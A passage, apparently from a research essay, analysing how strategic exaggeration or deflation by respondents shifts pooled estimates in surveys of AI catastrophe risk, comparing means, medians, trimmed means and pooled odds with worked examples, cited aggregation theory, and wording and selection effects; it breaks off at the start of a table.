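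Louis and colleagues tested this on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the group's number came to a starting point the experimenters had assigned them. Some groups combined their votes using the mean, some a trimmed mean and some the median. Under both kinds of mean, most votes were at one end of the scale or the other. A blend of the strategic prediction, weighted 77%, and the honest one, weighted 23%, best described the results. Votes were much less extreme under the median.

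Unlike survey respondents, the students could see one another's starting points and votes, and a screen continuously showed what they would earn if voting stopped at that moment. Most people would learn to exaggerate under those conditions. Renault and Trannoy cite an earlier experiment on averaging, by Marchese and Montefiori, that found no strong misreporting and results between what honest and strategic reporting would produce.

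Ski judging provides a test of trimming outside the laboratory. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where organisers began in the 2018/19 season to drop the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the gap was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming makes judges more sincere. I would put it more weakly, because the drop itself, 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.17, could be chance.

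The scores are also public, with the deleted ones crossed out, so a judge who doesn't want to look biased has a reason for restraint that an anonymous survey respondent lacks.

The geometric mean of odds is the pooling rule most vulnerable to exaggeration. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models people with opposing biases whose reports are averaged. Each exaggerates, then exaggerates more to offset the others, and only a limit on the permitted answers stops the escalation. An ordinary mean of probabilities has such limits at 0% and 100%, but the geometric mean of odds averages log-odds, which grow without limit in either direction as a probability approaches 0% or 100%.

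In the panel, the member who believes 40% can raise the geometric mean of odds to 39.6% by answering 99.999%. The member who believes 1% can then bring it back down to 1% by answering about one in 110 billion. Both can keep giving more extreme answers for as long as the organiser accepts them. Setting a highest and lowest permitted answer stops this escalation, but the pooled estimate then depends heavily on where those limits are.

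Limiting the permitted answers can also improve an ordinary mean. If nobody in the panel may answer above 50%, the strategic mean falls from 20% to 10%. With a ceiling of 58%, it is 11.6%, the same as the honest mean. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, finds that averaging can serve a group better than the median when the organiser chooses the permitted range well. This holds at least when people's private information is uniformly distributed or, for a wider class of distributions, when the group is large. But the right range is hard to choose. Nobody could have known to pick 58% without knowing what the five people believed, and a ceiling that low would prevent someone who sincerely believes 80% from saying so.

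### Pooling whole distributions

Some forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. For example, an expert might divide 100% among no catastrophe, a catastrophe with survivors, and extinction. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends Moulin's results to such forecasts. It is meant for cases where nobody can pay experts for accuracy because the event is too distant or too destructive.

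Laraki and Varloot's method uses thresholds on a scale of outcomes from mild to severe. Each expert's forecast implies a probability that the outcome will be no worse than a given threshold. At each threshold, the organiser takes the median of these probabilities, with or without fixed ballots. No expert can then bring the pooled probability at any threshold closer to their own by misreporting. Laraki and Varloot call this property level-strategyproofness.

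It doesn't protect the categories between thresholds. Suppose three experts hold these beliefs:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Expert B | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Expert C | 60% | 37% | 3% |

The medians are 80% for no catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which leaves 17% for the middle category, a smaller disaster. Expert A thinks the probability of a smaller disaster is 9%, and can lower the pooled figure by exaggerating the risk of extinction. If A reports 5% for extinction instead of 1%, the median for extinction rises to 5% and the middle category shrinks to 15%.

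Laraki and Varloot also prove that level-strategyproofness conflicts with several other reasonable requirements. One is that the pooled probability of any event should depend only on the probabilities the experts gave for that event. The only level-strategyproof rules that satisfy this are dictatorships, which copy one chosen expert's forecast. On a continuous scale, dictatorships are also the only level-strategyproof rules that both keep a forecast when all the experts agree on it and never rule out an event that every expert considers possible.

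On a continuous scale, no level-strategyproof rule, not even a dictatorship, can also treat as possible every outcome that at least one expert considers possible. Some experts may judge the pooled forecast by the probability it gives of crossing each threshold, others by the probability it gives each separate outcome. With four or more outcomes, only a dictatorship can keep both kinds of expert honest while also respecting any certainty they all share.

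Taking the median at each threshold can give minority views no weight. If two experts are certain that there will be no catastrophe and a third is certain that there will be one, the median gives a 0% chance of catastrophe. Laraki and Varloot's alternative, the proportional-cumulative, would give one in three. It uses evenly spaced fixed ballots, and for a yes-or-no question it is the same rule that gave the panel of five 20%. Both methods are level-strategyproof, so the choice between them depends on how much a minority should count.

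### When respondents want something else

All these guarantees assume that people want the published figure to match their beliefs. Moulin's theorem is about the result each person prefers, and Laraki and Varloot likewise treat an expert who reports their preferred output as truthful. Someone trying to influence policy may prefer a result quite different from what they believe.

Suppose the panelist who believes the probability is 5% thinks governments will ignore any figure below 10%. She wants the median to be 10%, so she answers 10%, and the median rises from 5% to 10%. The median is still strategyproof in Moulin's sense, because she has no reason to misstate the result she wants, but it gives her no reason to report her belief.

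Respondents may also care about the mean, which a journalist might quote instead of the median. The respondent who believes 40% then has a reason to answer 100% again, with no downside because the median won't move. To keep the median's protection against exaggeration, an organiser would have to publish only the median and withhold the individual answers so that nobody else could calculate the mean.

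Reporting the share of people who give at least 10% creates another incentive to misreport. In the honest panel, that share is 40%. The person who believes 5% can raise it to 60% by answering 10%, so a five-point lie moves the share by twenty points. The person who believes 40% can't raise it, because she is already counted. Rausser and colleagues observe that people can lie in yes-or-no reports but can't exaggerate. They also describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the fear of overshooting keeps some people honest in a small poll. As the poll grows, overshooting becomes less likely, and more people answer according to their biases.

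No pooling rule discourages exaggeration by a respondent who wants their number quoted. Organisers often publish the range of answers, as the summit poll did. A respondent who believes the probability is 40% can then change the panel's range from "1% to 40%" to "1% to 100%" by answering 100%.

### Persuading one listener

The example from thebigmuscle, in which someone who believes 10% says 20% to a friend at 1%, involves no published figure. The friend does the pooling. Suppose the friend gives the speaker's number a weight of w and keeps a weight of 1 − w on the original 1%. To bring the friend to 10%, the speaker must say

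r = 1% + 9%/w.

If the friend gives the speaker a weight w of 0.5, the speaker has to say 19%. If the friend grows wary and w falls to 0.25, the speaker has to say 37%. Below a weight of about 0.09, even 100% isn't enough. The 20% in the example would be exactly right if w were 0.47.

A sceptic has less room to exaggerate because a probability can't go below 0%. If w is 0.5, someone at 1% who wants to bring a 10% believer down to 1% would have to say −8%. Saying 0% brings the listener to 5%, which is only half a point lower than the 5.5% an honest answer would produce. The worried speaker gains 4.5 points by saying 19% instead of 10%.

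That seems to support thebigmuscle's hunch that the pressure is mostly towards exaggerating, but only if the listener averages probabilities. If the listener averages log-odds with equal weights, the sceptic can say 0.1% and bring the listener almost exactly to 1%, while the worried speaker has to say 55% to move a listener from 1% to 10%. People don't usually know which kind of averaging they do, so it is hard to say which side has the advantage in a real conversation.

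The friend may also realise that the speaker is exaggerating. Under ordinary averaging with w at 0.5, a friend who knows that a 10% believer would say 19% translates 19% back into 10% before giving it half weight, and ends up at 5.5%. To bring the friend to 10%, the speaker now has to say 37%. If the friend works that out as well, the speaker has to say 73%, and after one more round 145%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. Anyone who honestly says 10% has less and less effect with each round, because the friend assumes they are exaggerating too.

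Economists call messages "cheap talk" when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982, and Rausser and colleagues summarise it. In this model, an informed speaker wants the listener to settle on a number higher than the truth by a known amount. The listener wants the truth and allows for the bias. Unless the bias is zero, the speaker can credibly convey only a range.

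If the listener starts out thinking every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the speaker always wants the listener to end up nine points above the speaker's own estimate, the most informative conversation has two messages, "below 32%" and "above 32%". The listener takes these to mean 16% and 66%. A speaker who believes exactly 32% wants the listener at 41%, which is halfway between the two, so either message suits them equally. Everyone below 32% prefers the low message and everyone above prefers the high one, so nobody lies. Three ranges won't fit between 0% and 100%, because each has to be 36 points wider than the one below it. Whether a speaker says "70%" or "90%", the listener learns only that the speaker's estimate is above 32%.

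thebigmuscle's speaker differs from Crawford and Sobel's in one respect, which is that he wants his friend to end up at the number he really believes. He would have no reason to exaggerate if the friend simply adopted it. His incentive comes from the discount. In an online discussion of AI risk, someone with an estimate near 5% described getting there partly by deferring "at a discount" to better-informed people with higher estimates, and acknowledged that this probably encourages those people to give more extreme numbers. Another participant replied that such an incentive could exist, but that they didn't see it playing out.

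## How far a given share of misreporters moves the estimate

People with a reason to exaggerate may not all do it. If one respondent in twenty does, the published figure could be badly wrong or almost exactly right, depending on the pooling rule, how much those respondents exaggerate, and what they actually believe.

Statisticians usually start from a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, which treats the sample as a mixture:

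Q = (1 − ε)F + εH.

F is the distribution of honest answers, H is the distribution of false ones, and Q is the distribution the organiser sees. The contamination share, ε, is the fraction of answers that are not honest reports of belief. A lobbyist's 90%, an expressive 90% and a typing error all count equally toward ε. The model lets H be any distribution.

*Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides (Loh, 2023), starts with Huber's model and lists adversarial contamination among the modern extensions. False answers arrive at random in Huber's model, whereas an adversary picks them to do the most damage. AI risk surveys fall between the two, since respondents may choose false answers on purpose but usually can't see the other answers.

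For the mean, the arithmetic is simple. If the honest mean is 12% and a random 5% of respondents answer 90% instead of what they believe, the reported mean is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 90, or 15.9%. But people who exaggerate may not be a random 5%. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, treat separately the case where errors strike at random and the case where an answer's being false may depend on what the true answer would have been. The second case, corrupted data, is closer to what one would expect here, because worried people have more reason to inflate. If the 5% who answer 90% really believe 50%, they raise the mean by only 2 points, from 12% to 14%. Either way,

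shift in the mean = contamination share × average exaggeration,

where exaggeration is the stated probability minus the believed one, and is negative for people who deflate.

Misreporting moves the median only when a respondent's belief and report fall on opposite sides of it. If 5% of respondents believe a probability below the honest median but report one above it, the honest median is the 45th percentile of the reported probabilities. It doesn't matter whether they report a 6% or a 96% chance of catastrophe, as long as the figure is above the honest median.

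### Why breakdown points flatter the mean

Statisticians usually measure a pooling rule's resistance to false data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of false answers that can move the pooled figure as far as its scale allows. For measurements with no upper limit, such as incomes, one false entry can raise the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is about one half.

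Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this changes how the pooling methods rank. One person in a panel of twenty can move the mean by at most 5 points, and the mean can't reach 100% unless every answer is 100%. By the strict definition, then, the mean has a breakdown point of 100%, better than the median's. The geometric mean of odds has the worst possible breakdown point, since a single respondent can push it as close to zero as she likes.

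The definition is accurate for the geometric mean of odds but misleading for the mean, because someone who wants to raise the headline figure from 13% to 20% doesn't need to push it to 100%. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask how far a small share of false answers can move each figure.

### Two misreporters in a panel of twenty

The table uses twenty hypothetical people who believe these probabilities: 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. In each row after the first, two of them misreport, a contamination share of 10%. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest answers.

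| Who misreports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.9% | 8.0% | 5% | 4.5% | 40% |
| The 30% believer and one 20% believer say 90% | 19.4% | 13.0% | 5% | 6.1% | 40% |
| Both 2% believers say 50% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 50% |
| Two 1% believers say one in 100 million | 12.8% | 7.9% | 5% | 1.2% | 40% |

When two people who were already worried say 90%, the mean rises by half and the median doesn't change. Both were above the median and the 10% cutoff before they exaggerated. When the two people who believe 2% say 50%, they add fewer points to the total, but they cross both the median and the cutoff, so every column changes.

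Trimming helps less than one might expect: the trimmed mean rises by 5 points, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary mean. The organiser drops the two 90s, as intended, but keeps the sincere 50% and 80%, which trimming would have removed if everyone had been honest.

The median moves in steps. If only one of the two people who believe 2% says 50%, the median stays at 5%, because four people answered 5% and the middle two answers are still among them. If both say 50%, it rises to 7.5%. If one of the people who believe 1% does the same, it reaches 10%, so three misreporters out of twenty are enough to double it.

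In the last row, two people who believe 1% report one in 100 million. This barely affects the mean, since each can lower their answer by at most one percentage point, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by almost three-quarters. Inflators could in principle use extreme answers too. If the people who believe 30% and 20% both reported 99.999999%, the geometric mean of odds would rise to 25%. An organiser would probably query an answer like that, but "one in 100 million" sounds like an ordinary estimate of a remote risk.

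Inflators distort the mean most, and deflators distort the geometric mean of odds most, because most of the answers are low. A person who believes 5% can go up by 95 points but down by only 5, and it would take six people who believe 10%, all saying 0%, to cancel one person who exaggerates by 60 points. People who start high are an exception. If the 80% believer says 1% to seem respectable, she alone lowers the mean from 12.9% to 8.9%.

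### What misreporting could have done to the 2023 survey

The main question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey drew 1,321 answers, with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If sampling error were the only source of error, the mean would be accurate to within a point or so.

If 5% of the respondents, or 66 people, inflated their answers by an average of 60 points, they would have raised the mean by 3 points, and the honest mean would be 13.2%. The 3-point shift is nearly five times the standard error. About 14 such people would be enough to shift the mean by one standard error. Quadrupling the sample would halve the standard error, but the same 5% share of misreporters would still raise the mean by 3 points.

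Manski and Horowitz object to computing a single robust number in this situation. If nobody knows what the false answers replaced, even a very large sample can't determine the honest mean exactly, though it can often bound it. A crude bound uses only the 0–100% scale. If at most 5% of answers are false, the honest mean must be within 5 points of the reported 16.2%, so between 11.2% and 21.2%. If at most 10% are false, it is between 6.2% and 26.2%. Someone with the individual answers could narrow these ranges, since the suspect answers can't all have been 100%.

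Inflation would have to be very common to explain the 11.2-point gap between the mean and the 5% median. If each misreporter added 60 points to their sincere answer, almost 19% of the sample, or about 250 people, would have to have misreported, and all of them would have to have answered 60% or more. A skewed distribution of sincere opinions produces the same gap without any misreporting, as in the honest row of the twenty-person table.

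The median is less sensitive to inflated answers. If 5% of respondents raised their answers from below the median to above it, the honest median is the reported 45th percentile. AI Impacts puts that percentile at 5%, the same as the reported median, because so many people answer 5%. It calculated the figure for a different purpose, to check whether unconcerned people dropping out could have biased the result, and it combined the three wordings of the extinction question.

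On the five-outcome question, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of participants gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes and 37.8% gave at least 10%. So 42.2% gave less than 5%, and a fifth gave between 5% and just under 10%. Misreporting could have lifted the median to 5% from something lower only if more than 7.8% of the sample, over 200 people, reported at least 5% while believing the probability was lower than that.

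Inflated answers can raise the median only if they come from people whose true estimate is no higher than the median of 5%, and such inflators would be unusual. Only 10.3% of respondents told AI Impacts that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the committed campaigners are mostly in that group, many of them presumably already put the probability above 5%, and their exaggeration would raise the mean but not the median.

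Deflation could shift the main question's median much more easily than inflation could. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, 47% of those who got the main wording gave at least 10%. If another 3% (roughly 40 of 1,321 people) believed 10% or more but wrote 5% or less, the honest median is 10%, twice the published 5%. For the version with a 100-year limit, where 41% gave at least 10%, an honest median of 10% would require about 9% of the sample to have misreported this way.

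The median is somewhat less safe to quote than people commonly think. Extreme answers such as 90% have little effect on it, but small misreports near the middle of the distribution can move it. One example is a cautious researcher who believes 10% but writes 5% because it sounds more sensible. Nothing in the survey suggests or rules out that 40 people did this.

The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% can shift by as much as the share who misreport. If 5% misreported, they could account for 5 of the 47 percentage points. That distortion would be several times the standard error of about 1.4 points, even if each misreporter changed their answer only slightly, for example from 9% to 10%.

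Some misreporting may not be strategic. AI Impacts suggests that some people who entered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. It correctly notes in its FAQ that this would not matter for the median and would barely matter for the mean, but it would greatly affect an estimate that pooled the same answers by odds. If a tenth of the sample wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.1 percentage points and cut the pooled odds by 60%.

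### Small panels

Most other groups that researchers ask about AI catastrophe are far smaller. The XPT had answers from 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts and 15 general experts on existential risk about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the rest the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The next table shows how far one answer can move the pooled estimate in panels of these sizes. In the third column, one person who believes 10% says 90%. In the fourth, one person honestly answers zero, and the organiser replaces that zero with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million.

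| Panel | Answers | Change in the mean | Change in the pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT general risk experts | 15 | +5.3 points | −75% |
| XPT AI experts | 29 | +2.8 points | −51% |
| XPT superforecasters | 88 | +0.9 points | −21% |
| AI Impacts, main version | 1,321 | +0.06 points | −2% |

If three of the 88 superforecasters answered zero, the organiser's choice of how to handle those zeros would be enough to halve the pooled odds. A respondent who understood this could deliberately get the same effect by answering one in a quadrillion. The problem is probably worse for nearer dates, since the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

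The headline XPT figures are medians, so a zero affects them no more than any other low answer. But with only 29 AI experts, a few misreporters can move the median much more than they could in the big survey. Apart from two very low answers, the experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a ratio scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty. With 27 estimates across three orders of magnitude, each was on average about 1.3 times the one below it. If one expert moved from below the median to above it, the median would rise from 3% to about 4%. If three did, it would pass 6%. These figures are rough because the real answers cluster, but they suggest that a contamination share of 10% could double the experts' median.

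The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about an eighth of the experts' 3%. Three misreporting experts could make the gap look twice or half as large as it is, but they couldn't close it.

### What robust pooling throws away

Publishing the median or a trimmed mean makes the estimate harder to inflate, but when answers are skewed it also changes what is being estimated. This matters little in the problems robust statistics was first developed for. Loh's example is a distribution that is symmetric around its centre, where the mean and the median of clean data estimate the same thing, and Huber's own solution was an estimator partway between them. Answers about AI catastrophe, however, are heavily skewed. The honest answers in the twenty-person panel have a mean of 12.9% and a median of 5%, so switching from the mean to the median changes the figure by far more than the two liars in the table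 did.

Suppose a government could certainly prevent the catastrophe by spending 10% of what the catastrophe would cost. The spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. A government that thinks each of the twenty people is equally likely to be right minimises its expected loss by using the mean, which is 12.9%, so it should spend the money. If it used the median (5%) or the trimmed mean (8%) instead, it would not spend. Half of the honest mean comes from the two people who report 50% and 80%, and trimming removes both.

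The mean can also lead to the wrong decision. If prevention cost 15% of the loss instead, it would not be worthwhile at the honest mean of 12.9%, but it would appear worthwhile at the 19.4% that two inflators can produce. Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely the high answers are to be sincere, and on whether a sincere 80% deserves as much weight as a sincere 5%. A government that believes most very high answers are honest mistakes has a reason to discount them even if nobody is lying.

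Theory gives a reason to take extreme answers seriously. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) study honest experts who start from a shared prior and update correctly on private evidence. In that setting, an expert who says 0% or 100% is always right, and everyone should adopt her forecast. Suppose the prior is 50%, one expert learns nothing and another learns the answer. Averaging their forecasts gives 25% or 75%, which is only halfway from the prior to the correct answer. In a panel of twenty with only one informed member, the median would stay at 50%.

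Following whoever is most extreme doesn't work either. Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which the less informed expert says 20% and the better informed one, who has seen the same evidence and more, says 70%. Since 20% is further from 50%, the rule picks the wrong expert. In the worst cases they examine, this rule does worse than plain averaging. These results assume honest reports. Once people can misreport, a certain-sounding answer could come from someone who knows or from someone who wants attention, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

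An organiser who ignores most of the forecasts also gives up the benefit of averaging the honest ones. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that the average does substantially better than one expert picked at random. They assume that the experts' evidence overlaps, so that each extra piece adds less than the one before. If the organiser also knows the prior, they can do better still by "extremizing", or moving the average further away from the prior.

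Extremizing, which moves the average further from the experts' shared prior, makes exaggeration worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a formula for how far to move it, and for twenty experts the factor is about 1.68. If the panel's shared prior were 2%, the honest average of 12.9% would become 20.3%. With the two inflators saying 90%, the average of 19.4% would become 31.2%, so their exaggeration would add 10.9 points instead of 6.5. Neyman also warns that the method doesn't generally make sense for probabilities, since it can produce answers below 0% or above 100%. A better formula would have the same trade-off, because any method that amplifies the average to get more out of honest evidence also amplifies the effect of misreports.

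### Pooling when some experts want to mislead

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) comes closest to treating this problem directly. In its model, each of n experts privately sees a "high" or "low" signal. Honest experts report their signals, but up to k of the n are adversaries who know the true outcome, see everyone else's reports, and can coordinate. The organiser sees only how many experts said "high" and must turn that count into a probability. The organiser tries to minimise regret under the worst possible combination of signals and lies, where regret is the extra loss compared with someone who knows how the honest experts' signals relate to the truth and to each other.

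If loss is the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. With x "high" reports out of n, that gives

f(x) = (x − k)/(n − 2k),

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least n − k. With twenty experts, two possible adversaries and eight "high" reports, the answer is 6/16, or 37.5%, instead of 40%.

The proof works only if the adversaries' share of the panel is below a limit. That limit is 37.5% if both outcomes start out equally likely and honest signals are right 80% of the time. Above it, the organiser does best to ignore the reports and always give the same answer. Below it, the regret depends on the adversaries' share of the panel, not their number, so recruiting more experts doesn't help if the same fraction of them are dishonest. Similarly, a larger sample reduced only the sampling error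 in the mean of the AI Impacts survey.

This gives trimming a better justification than custom, but several of the assumptions fail for a survey about AI catastrophe. Respondents give probabilities rather than one of two signals, they don't share a prior, and nobody knows k. Not knowing k is the least troublesome of these, because regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in guessing it. Guo and Kong also assume that a "high" signal makes the event more likely than not. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe still put it well below 50%, and the model does not distinguish their 20% from somebody else's 0.1%.

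The choice of loss also matters. Under squared error, the basis of the Brier score, the best rule depends on the prior and on how accurate the experts are. If the organiser knows none of this, no rule beats answering 50% every time, even when everyone is honest.

The results are worse when experts report probabilities. In an appendix, Guo and Kong prove that for a yes-or-no question, one adversary can be enough to make the panel useless, no matter how many honest experts there are. Suppose one expert knows the truth and reports 0% or 100%, while the other honest experts know nothing and report 50%. The adversary reports the opposite of the informed expert. Whatever the truth is, the organiser sees one 0%, one 100% and the rest at 50%, and can do no better than an estimate of 50%.

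That extreme worst case requires a panel in which one person knows everything and the rest know nothing, and an adversary who knows who is right. Nobody who answers these surveys knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Guo and Kong also relate the possible damage to how much any k experts could affect an ideal forecast, and in a survey of a thousand people with similar, partial evidence, 50 of them probably couldn't affect it very much. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that holds regardless of who knows what, so an organiser who claims that a pooled probability is safe from manipulation is assuming something about how knowledge is spread across the panel.

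Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers, each about 85% accurate, to judge whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats, and then added adversarial ones. When the adversaries always opposed the honest majority, plain averaging did well with a few of them and badly with many. When the adversaries were few and answered at random, averaging beat the robust rule, which was too cautious because it was designed for a more harmful attack.

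A person who shades her p(doom) differs from Guo and Kong's adversaries, who want the forecast to be wrong. She wants to raise or lower it, usually because she thinks the pool is wrong and she is right. If she is right, her exaggeration may even bring the pooled figure closer to the truth. A rule that defends against the worst possible liar could therefore discount her report too much, and the organiser still wouldn't know what she believes.

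Neyman's thesis lists strategic experts among the open questions in the field: "What if the experts are strategic? Perhaps they want to influence the aggregate forecast." Some related work deals with such experts by assuming that the organiser can pay them. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024), which uses tomorrow's weather as its example, notes that honesty is easy to secure with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. Experts could not be paid this way after human extinction.

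Two papers from 2026 do little to settle how far a given share of misreporters moves the estimate. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to allow for behavioural and strategic deviations, and cites Guo and Kong as its example of work on adversarial experts. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show how to combine several experts into a new one that is more informative and still calibrated, meaning that events it calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. They assume that the original experts are also calibrated and "always report their best-effort forecast". Their method also requires knowing how each expert's forecasts vary across many possible situations, which a hospital might learn from years of patient records. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, and a respondent who reports strategically to influence the result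 violates the best-effort assumption.

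## Wording, selection and refusal as rival explanations

Even if nobody who answers a survey about AI catastrophe misreports, the pooled figure can double or halve depending on how the organisers word the question and who replies. Wording and selection could often explain a surprising figure, so anyone who blames strategic reports has to rule out both explanations.

### The same people, asked differently

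The clearest evidence on wording comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which assigned the three direct questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. Yet the median was 5% for the main version and 10% for the version about loss of control. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Respondents put it higher anyway, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category.

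Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the groups. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, and Grace and colleagues report the same two medians from the 2022 survey. Lobbying is also a poor explanation, because random assignment should have put about the same share of lobbyists in each group.

The mean answer for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question was only 9%, from largely the same people. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, which should if anything have made them more worried. But they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they could raise one only by lowering another, a trade-off they don't face when typing a single number into a box.

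Forecast dates are just as sensitive to wording. When the survey gave respondents a fixed probability of 50% and asked how many years it would take for machines to outperform humans at every task, their pooled forecast was 17 years. When it gave them fixed years and asked for probabilities, the pooled forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Strategic reporting is an unlikely explanation for this gap, because it would require half the sample to be lobbying for a later date.

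The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a side study to the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

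The second drop is by a factor of 600,000. A few deflators couldn't have caused it, because at least half the answers had to be 1 in 30 million or lower.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell which mattered more. Experiments on other rare hazards suggest that format matters a good deal by itself. People gave very different estimates on "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" scales, even after seeing comparison risks. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" may type 1% into a percentage box but write a million after "1 in", without trying to influence anybody in either case.

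The lightning example could have lowered answers as easily as the percentage box raised them, so we can't assume that the tiny number is the real belief and the 2% an artefact. The institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the possibility. If that's right, merely asking about extinction raises estimates, and there may be no neutral way to ask.

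It is unknown whether experts are this malleable. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the XPT report, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

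The graduates' median for extinction was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, which suggests that many people who would give a tiny probability in one format answer around 5% in the other. This weakens AI Impacts' argument that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why she would answer 5%. AI Impacts is more persuasive when it points out that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, since people whose real guess was one in a million are unlikely to give those answers. It also knows of no other study that has found such an effect of format.

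Even a much weaker effect would matter. If odds and examples lowered the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts by a sixth as many orders of magnitude as they lowered the graduates' median, the experts' median would fall by a factor of about nine, more than the gap between them and the superforecasters.

### Choosing whom to ask

In May 2021, a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The second was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40% and the median was 30%.

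Five of the 44 respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean estimate was 80%. Without them, the mean is about 35%. Another 17 didn't name an employer and may include more MIRI staff. If they are excluded too, the mean of the remaining 22 is 28%. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they weren't heavily overrepresented among those who replied. They affected the mean because the organiser chose to invite a small institution whose staff hold unusually high estimates.

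A similar survey of 75 people had a mean answer of 23% and a median of 10%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The organisers had invited several of the same groups, left out OpenAI and DeepMind, and added groups with broader interests. Their question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers.

Removing the five MIRI respondents narrows the 17-point gap between the two means by only about 5 points. Wording could account for some of the rest. The survey of 75 people listed its answer options starting from the lowest, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made small numbers look normal. People could read the MIRI researcher's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" in very different ways. One apparently honest respondent answered 50% but commented that the answer would be more like 15% on the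 most plausible narrow reading, a difference of 35 points.

One person discussing the results proposed a strategic explanation, that researchers lower their estimates in public to avoid seeming weird. This would explain why the anonymous survey came out higher than most estimates published by individuals. But three earlier surveys were also anonymous and produced lower figures, so this fear, even if real, doesn't explain why this survey differed from those three.

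Self-selection by respondents can affect estimates more than the choice of institutions to survey. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book on AI and extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports estimates of existential risk from AI by 89 audience members who completed surveys both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend a talk about such a book are presumably more worried than most.

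The selection is easier to see in one of their questions, because other pollsters had used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Concern may have grown since then, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points between people at Harvard events and Harvard undergraduates.

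The probability question differed more from the AI Impacts version. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they chose from seven ranges instead of filling in an empty box. Kestin and Soares counted everyone in the lowest range, under 5%, as 2.5%, so a sceptic who believed one in a million still added 2.5 points to the total. These details probably raised the mean somewhat. The talk raised it to 56.9%, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed, even though the polling was anonymous.

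The last column puts these gaps on a common scale by giving the share of respondents who would have to inflate their answers by 60 percentage points to produce the same difference in means.

| Comparison | Means | Gap | Equivalent share inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
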